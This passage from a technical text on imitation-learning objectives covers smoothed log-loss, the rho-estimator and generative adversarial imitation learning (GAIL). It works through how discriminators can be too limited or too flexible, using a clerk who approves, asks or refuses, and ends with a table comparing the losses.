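Smoothing does not fix how log-loss ranks models on long sequences. Suppose Model A is perfect except on Welsh letters, which make up one letter in 10,000, and gives the correct Welsh tokens zero probability. Its smoothed loss is about 6,200 nats on each Welsh letter, or 0.62 on average over all letters. Model B, which makes a mistake in 1% of all letters, averages 0.011, so training still picks Model B even though it makes mistakes more often. Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee no longer depends on the largest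 ratio between the two models' probabilities, but it keeps the factor of about $H$.

The teacher's probabilities also make the ρ-estimator easier to train. Training can compare each candidate with the teacher directly, so it no longer also has to search for the candidate's strongest rival. But the loss still doesn't split into a separate term for each token.

### Adversarial imitation

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the missing probabilities with a second network. This *discriminator* learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the model's. If $D(x, a)$ is its estimate of the probability that the demonstrator took action $a$ in context $x$, the basic objective is

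$$\min_q \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{p}[\ln D(x,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln(1 - D(x,a))].$$

For a fixed model, the best discriminator is $p/(p+q)$. Substituting this into the objective gives twice the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between $p$ and $q$, minus $2 \ln 2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mixture from the previous equation at $\beta = \tfrac12$, so it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and the optimum is again the demonstrator's distribution.

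The method doesn't need the demonstrator's probabilities, but the model has to act during training. Rohatgi and colleagues note that methods of this kind require interaction with the environment or knowledge of how it responds. A text model only has to generate tokens, but a driving model has to drive a car or use a good simulator.

In return, training covers the contexts that the model itself reaches. The driving model that brakes when it sees the brake light has a low loss on recordings, but a discriminator that receives both the road and the pedal could easily distinguish it from the human. When a pedestrian is in the road, the human brakes in every second and the model brakes in only about 5% of them.

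Like total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit (ln 2) and penalizes omissions lightly. Never refusing adds 0.0035 nats to the divergence. A single bell curve trained this way would go around the obstacle on one side only.

The discriminator can fail as learned rewards do, because it is also a function fitted to data that a model then maximizes. Suppose its training stopped when the model's probabilities were 60% for approving, 39% for asking a question and 1% for refusing. It would rate approvals at 0.54, questions at 0.43 and refusals at 0.50, and a model that maximized those ratings would approve everything. Nothing corrects this when the reward is frozen, but the discriminator normally keeps learning. Once the model approves everything, any request for more information must come from the clerk, so the discriminator rates such requests higher and the model moves back.

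The correction works only for differences that the discriminator can represent. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of training as the discriminator raising a lower bound on the divergence while the model lowers it. If the discriminator is too limited, the bound can reach its minimum while the divergence stays above zero. For example, a discriminator that receives only whether a request was approved can't distinguish the clerk from a model that approves 70%, asks on 15% and refuses 15%. The objective is then at its minimum, even though the model refuses fifteen times as often as the clerk.

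A discriminator can also be too flexible. If it memorizes 100 records that contain no refusals, it labels every refusal as the model's output, and the model learns never to refuse. Held-out log-loss would reveal that mistake if the held-out records included a refusal. The adversarial objective has no equally simple check, because its value depends on how good the discriminator is.

| Loss | What it needs | What a limited model does | Main risk |
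|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | Records | Gives some probability to every demonstrated behavior, and to what lies between | Behavior that nobody demonstrated |
| Brier or spherical, per token | Records | Can leave out rare actions at little cost | Slow training from scratch, weak hold on the tail |
| Total variation | The demonstrator's probabilities for recorded actions | Fits the majority and can ignore a minority | The estimate from records alone is improper |
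| Smoothed log-loss | The demonstrator's probabilities for recorded actions | Like log-loss, but with a finite penalty for omissions | Still misranks models on long sequences |
| Reverse KL | The demonstrator's probabilities for the model's own actions | Concentrates on the most common behavior | Lost variety, and the teacher's errors |
| Adversarial imitation | Records, and a model that can act during training | Can leave out rare actions at little cost | A model that satisfies the discriminator without matching the demonstrator |
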